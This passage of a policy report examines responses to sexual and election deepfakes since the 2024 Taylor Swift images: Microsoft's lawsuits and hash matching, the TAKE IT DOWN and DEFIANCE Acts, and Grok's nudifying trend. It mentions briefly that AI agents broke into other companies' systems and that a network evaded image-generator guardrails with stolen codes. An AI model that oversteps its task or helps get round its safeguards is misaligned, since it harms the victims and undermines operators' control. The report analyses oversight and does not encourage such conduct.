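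Trump posted pictures falsely suggesting that Swift had endorsed him. Labels on the AI-made ones would have corrected only part of this, since a person could have made the same pictures with Photoshop. Truth Social, where he posted them, had not signed the Munich accord, and he owned most of its parent company. In September Swift endorsed Kamala Harris and mentioned the fake endorsement as one reason for stating her position publicly.

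### Did deepfakes change the results?

Deepfakes probably did not change the outcome of any major election in 2024. The Brennan Center, which takes the threat seriously, wrote that there was no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had done so. Researchers also found fewer cases than many people had feared. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found 215 instances of deceptive election deepfakes across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections that year, according to CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation*.

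Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 cases in Wired magazine's worldwide database and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some were parody, and in others campaigns used AI openly. One candidate with laryngitis, for example, used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making something similar without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cited a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the US election, in which "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or misleading captions, were seven times as common as AI-made content.

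Their explanation supports what Nadella said in London. AI makes a fake easier to produce but not to distribute, and the people most ready to believe a political fake usually agree with its message already. Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted before the elections that AI would not cause a flood of misinformation, so they were not neutral judges, but they published their classification of the cases for others to check. A bigger weakness is that a database of known cases leaves out deepfakes that nobody noticed or that circulated only in private messages.

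Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at the US election in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*. They collected 231 deepfakes (169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips) that appeared on social media between May and December 2024. Of these, 111 depicted Trump and 79 depicted Harris. They found none on most days. Six days between 14 and 20 August account for 149, or almost two thirds, with a peak of 50 on 18 August, the day of Trump's Swift post.

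The researchers concluded that such spikes came before important election events, in this case the Democratic convention. That conclusion is shaky. They say the convention began on 21 August, but it opened on 19 August, so two of the six days fell during it. X's chatbot, Grok, also gained an image generator with few restrictions in mid-August, which could explain the spike just as well. The researchers say they studied correlation, not causation. They also excluded 59 items that were no longer online, so their data can't show how much platforms removed.

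None of this strongly supports the claim that there was "enough technology". Elections can escape serious harm because the defenses worked or because few people mounted a serious attack. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) points to the second explanation. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators mostly made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone rather than smear an opponent, because they wanted to avoid legal trouble and reputational damage. If so, watermarks and detectors contributed little to the outcome. Creators could also become less restrained if they thought these penalties were less likely, and image and video generators have improved a great deal since 2024.

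The Brennan Center objects that election results alone don't show the slower damage to what voters are willing to believe. One example is the "liar's dividend", in which a politician dismisses a genuine but embarrassing recording as AI-made. Detectors help only a little, because a politician can always dispute their scores. Digital signatures help more, because a news organization that signs its footage when recording it can later prove that nobody has altered it. Microsoft offered its signing tool to selected newsrooms in 2024, and this may be the best use of the technology Nadella had in mind, though it does not stop fake recordings.

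## What became of the call for guardrails, norms and law?

In the NBC interview, Nadella named three remedies: guardrails in the technology, shared norms, and cooperation between law enforcement and tech platforms. He did not ask for new laws. VentureBeat noted this at the time and called his support for working with lawmakers "lukewarm".

That is a fair reading of the interview, and the omission mattered because federal prosecutors had little law to enforce. Congress had given victims of non-consensual intimate imagery a right to sue in 2022, but no federal criminal law specifically covered sharing it. Most states had such laws, but many did not clearly cover deepfakes. In May 2023, Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman from New York, had introduced the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act to fill part of the gap. It would have made sharing explicit deepfakes without consent a federal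 crime, with up to ten years in prison.

### What Microsoft asked Congress for

Microsoft went further than Nadella within three weeks. On 13 February 2024 its president, Brad Smith, set out a six-point plan in *Combating abusive AI-generated content*. The plan covered safer AI systems, provenance data, removal of abusive content from Microsoft's own services, cooperation with other companies and governments, public education, and legislation. Smith wrote that some of the new threats "will require the development of new laws", but he didn't name a bill. He listed "nonconsensual pornography" among the harms without mentioning the Swift images.

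On 30 July, Smith (2024) made specific requests in *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content*. He asked Congress for a law against deepfake fraud and a requirement that AI companies label synthetic media. He also wanted state and federal laws on intimate images and child sexual abuse material to cover AI-generated content. He was introducing a 42-page Microsoft white paper of the same title, which endorsed two bills on intimate images. The first was the SHIELD Act, which the Senate had passed that month and which would have made it a federal crime to distribute intimate images without consent. The second, which Microsoft was now backing six months after the interview, was Morelle's bill, which VentureBeat had described in its article about Nadella.

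Part of Morelle's bill suited Microsoft well. By the company's description, the bill would hold AI services accountable but exempt those that made voluntary, good-faith efforts to restrict deepfakes and gave victims some recourse. Microsoft called this "common-sense". The exemption would also help a company whose filters had failed, provided it had tried, and Shane Jones disputed that Microsoft had tried hard enough with Designer.

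Other recommendations had no such obvious benefit for the company. Microsoft wanted states to punish people who knowingly make or share these images, without requiring proof that they meant to distress the victim. That would matter in a case like Swift's, because the 4chan users were competing to get past filters and a prosecutor might struggle to prove that any of them meant to distress her.

Microsoft (2024) repeated its request for a federal law in a September letter to 14 senators who had written to the company about intimate images. The European Seniors' Union's *Joint Letter Protecting the Public from Abusive AI generated content* (2025) introduced a Microsoft policy paper making similar proposals for the EU, with the use of fake intimate images against women among its main concerns.

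### Guardrails, and a lawsuit against people who broke them

Microsoft's January 2024 changes to Designer did not end the abuse of its image generators. That July, the head of the company's AI incident team noticed somebody using a customer's stolen access code to make sexualized images of celebrities. His team canceled the code, but more stolen codes soon appeared on an anonymous message board.

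In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, in what it later called its first legal case to stop people from creating harmful AI content. The court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam (*Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, 2025). It alleged that they belonged to a network it calls Storm-2139, in which some members built tools for abusing AI services, others adapted and sold the tools, and customers used them to make harmful images. The services included the version of OpenAI's models that Microsoft sells to businesses through its Azure cloud. The complaint also covers DALL-E, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*.

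By May 2025 Microsoft was attributing thousands of abusive images to the network and referring other people to law enforcement for possible criminal charges. It did not name the celebrities, and it kept the images out of its court filings to avoid spreading them further. These are Microsoft's allegations, but they describe the kind of cooperation between a company and the legal system that Nadella had asked for. Axios' *Microsoft identifies developers it says evaded AI guardrails* (2025) pointed out that guardrails work only when technical and legal systems can enforce them.

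The case is less useful as a model for the Swift images. The two statutes Microsoft named in its account, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, deal with computer break-ins and copyright. They suit a case against people who allegedly stole access to paid accounts. The users in the 4chan thread had free tools that anyone could open, so a suit against them would probably have needed another basis, such as Microsoft's terms of use.

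Microsoft also said the lawsuit would deter others. It cited the reaction of the network's members, who had panicked, blamed one another and sent the company's lawyers tips. Some had also posted the lawyers' personal information online. These reactions show that the suit disrupted one group, but give little evidence of whether it deterred anyone else.

Provenance data helped the investigators more than it had helped voters. Microsoft said its Content Credentials helped establish where many of the images came from. The network's software had allegedly saved pictures to a computer in Virginia, so investigators may have had original files, not just copies that had lost their provenance data on social media.

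According to the white paper, Microsoft had been attaching these records to Designer's images since the end of 2023. If that is right, and Designer made the January 2024 Swift pictures, the original files should have contained one. Nobody has published such a file. The copies on X can't settle the matter because they may have lost their records.

### Taking images out of Bing

Microsoft's other main effort deals with pictures that already exist. StopNCII is a free service, run by the British charity SWGfL, for adults who fear that someone will share intimate images of them, whether real or AI-made. A person selects a picture on their own phone or computer, and software there turns it into a hash, a digital fingerprint designed to match copies of the picture. Only the hash leaves the device. Participating companies compare it with the hashes of pictures on their services and can remove any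 matches.

In March 2024 Microsoft gave StopNCII a version of PhotoDNA, Microsoft's matching technology, and then tested StopNCII's hashes in Bing's image search. Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024) reports that the company had taken action on 268,899 images by the end of August. SWGfL's *Microsoft Bing Becomes First Search Engine to Partner with StopNCII.org* confirms that Bing was the first search engine to join.

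That is a large number for a pilot, and the clearest measure Microsoft has given of its work on intimate images. It doesn't show how many people the pilot helped, since one person can have many pictures online, or how many of the pictures were deepfakes. Removing a picture from Bing's results leaves it on the website that hosts it, but makes it harder to find. In London, Nadella had called for this control over distribution.

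In May 2026 Microsoft extended the system to OneDrive, Xbox and the free version of Teams, according to its *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026). The company promised human review of reported cases and a way to appeal. It is hard to call this moving fast, because the expansion came more than a year and a half after Microsoft announced the Bing pilot.

Hashes are also weak against deepfakes because a person with an image generator can make a new picture in seconds, and a victim would have to find and submit each one. Swift's fakes came from a daily contest, so she would have had to keep submitting new ones.

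### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Congress passed neither of the bills Microsoft had endorsed in 2024, but it did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which has much the same aim. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The law covers real, altered and AI-generated images, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Starts Enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Microsoft says it advocated for the law.

Under the Act, people who publish intimate images without consent can face criminal penalties. Websites, apps and other services that host users' content must give people a way to request removal, and must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. This removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, after platforms had a year to prepare. The law firm Orrick's guide, *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), puts the civil penalty for platforms at $53,088 per violation.

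The Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty. The week before the deadline, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 companies, including Microsoft and X, to remind them of the duty (FTC, 2026). The agency also opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore requests or have no process for receiving them.

Later in May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" websites, which use AI to undress people in photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). It told them to comply immediately or face legal action, but said it had not formally determined that they had broken the law. In September the FTC was still encouraging victims to send in complaints, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). The agency has said it is investigating violations, but no FTC lawsuit under the Act has come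 to light.

TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026) reported in June that the Justice Department had also taken over several domains. A similar site had left its watermark on copies of the Swift images.

The Act's 48-hour limit would not have made X remove the post that drew most of the attention any sooner. X took it down after around 17 hours, which would have met the deadline even if Swift had sent a request the moment it appeared. The duty to remove identical copies might have helped Swift more, because other accounts kept reposting the pictures. The criminal penalties might have discouraged some of those users, if they thought anyone would identify them.

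The removal duty also applies to hosting a picture, not making one. Even the FTC's complaint against the nudify sites was partly that they had no process for removing pictures. An image generator with weak filters doesn't break this rule if it produces a deepfake that a user posts elsewhere. For ordinary victims, whose pictures may stay up for months, a 48-hour deadline is a much bigger improvement.

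### The DEFIANCE Act

A second bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue. The Senate passed it on 13 January 2026, but the House had not voted on it by 2 December, according to Semblen's tracking page, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026).

Under the bill, a person shown in a sexually explicit deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, asked for and received it, or kept it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the person did not consent, or recklessly ignored the possibility. Labeling the image as fake would be no defense. Victims could claim damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. They could instead claim their actual losses and the defendant's profits. They would have ten years to sue from when they discovered the image or turned 18, whichever came later.

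The bill covers people who make deepfakes as well as those who post them, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty cannot do. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy group, supports it because it targets these people rather than the platforms. Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to an earlier version in 2024, arguing that it was so broad that platforms could face many lawsuits even when they were trying to remove deepfakes. OpenAI endorsed the bill in November 2026. Microsoft had endorsed a right to sue in 2024, as part of Morelle's bill.

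On 17 November the media personality Paris Hilton went to the Capitol to ask the House for a vote. She said more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). Fight for the Future warns on its campaign page, *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, that supporters will have to start over if the House doesn't vote before Congress adjourns.

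Even if the bill passes, its right to sue would help only victims who can identify the person responsible. Swift could afford investigators and lawyers, but the people on 4chan were anonymous. The bill would probably do more for a victim whose classmate or former partner made the pictures.

### Grok and the missing norms

Nadella had hoped for "convergence on certain norms". The clearest test of this was Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X. Grok produced sexualized images of real people, including Swift. From May 2025, users posted requests for it to undress women in photographs, and by the end of December this had become a trend. A user would reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly.

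The scale was far larger than in January 2024. One analysis, covering 24 hours on 5 and 6 January 2026, estimated that Grok was making 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour, 84 times as many as the five biggest deepfake websites combined. Some of Grok's images showed children.

In 2024, one company's tool had probably made the pictures and another company's platform had spread them, so each could blame the other. Musk's companies ran both the generator and the platform, and could have used either to stop the trend. On 9 January they limited Grok's public image replies to paying subscribers, but everyone could still alter photographs through X's editing button or Grok's own app. On 14 January xAI announced that users on X could no longer put real people in revealing clothing. Some users still could, and people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June.

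Governments reacted much more strongly than they had to the Swift images. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney general opened investigations, and the British government brought into force a law against creating intimate images of people without their consent, not just sharing them. This was some convergence, but only among governments, and only after a major company had ignored the norm that Nadella seemed to take for granted.

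People also agree less about the norm than it seems. Many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis or transparent clothes, not naked, and laws on intimate images may not cover such pictures. In April 2026, Canadian lawmakers amended a criminal bill to include "nearly nude" images but rejected a broader proposal on sexualized or humiliating ones, such as pictures of women covered in blood or bruises.

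Masnick (2026), who writes about technology law at Techdirt, thinks people should shun both nudify apps and the use of Grok for the same purpose, but he says norms "take time to form". He was writing about a lawsuit in which xAI asked a court to block Minnesota's new ban on "nudification" technology. He dislikes xAI's product but thinks the company has a good case, because the ban is so broad that it very likely violates the First Amendment. He argues that a badly written law doesn't help norms form and lets Musk pose as a defender of free speech. This complicates Nadella's picture of law and norms working together.

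Microsoft had some connection to the Grok affair because it had begun offering Grok 3, one of xAI's language models, to customers of its Azure cloud in May 2025. In its May 2026 post on intimate images, Microsoft welcomed the EU's work against "nudification" apps and said it was following Ofcom's new requirements, but it didn't mention Grok. The contractors' documents showed that Microsoft's own Copilot was also receiving requests to sexualize photographs of women.

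### Nadella's "emergency brake"

Nadella made a more specific proposal about controlling AI in October 2026, but it concerned a different risk. He argued in a post on X that companies should treat powerful AI models as possible insider threats, according to *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. He wanted an authorized person to be able to "pause or shut down a model mid-task". He was responding to a series of incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had done things nobody intended, including breaking into other companies' systems.

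An emergency brake of this kind would do little about sexual deepfakes. The operator of an agent that breaks into a company has every reason to stop it, because the operator doesn't want the break-in. But an image generator that undresses a woman in a photograph is doing what its user asked, and the woman, who has a reason to stop it, has no access to the brake. Nadella's post also said that companies deploying advanced AI should not simply rely on assurances from the companies that make the models, which applies better to the events of 2024. When Jones reported a weakness in DALL-E 3, Microsoft told him to take it up with OpenAI.
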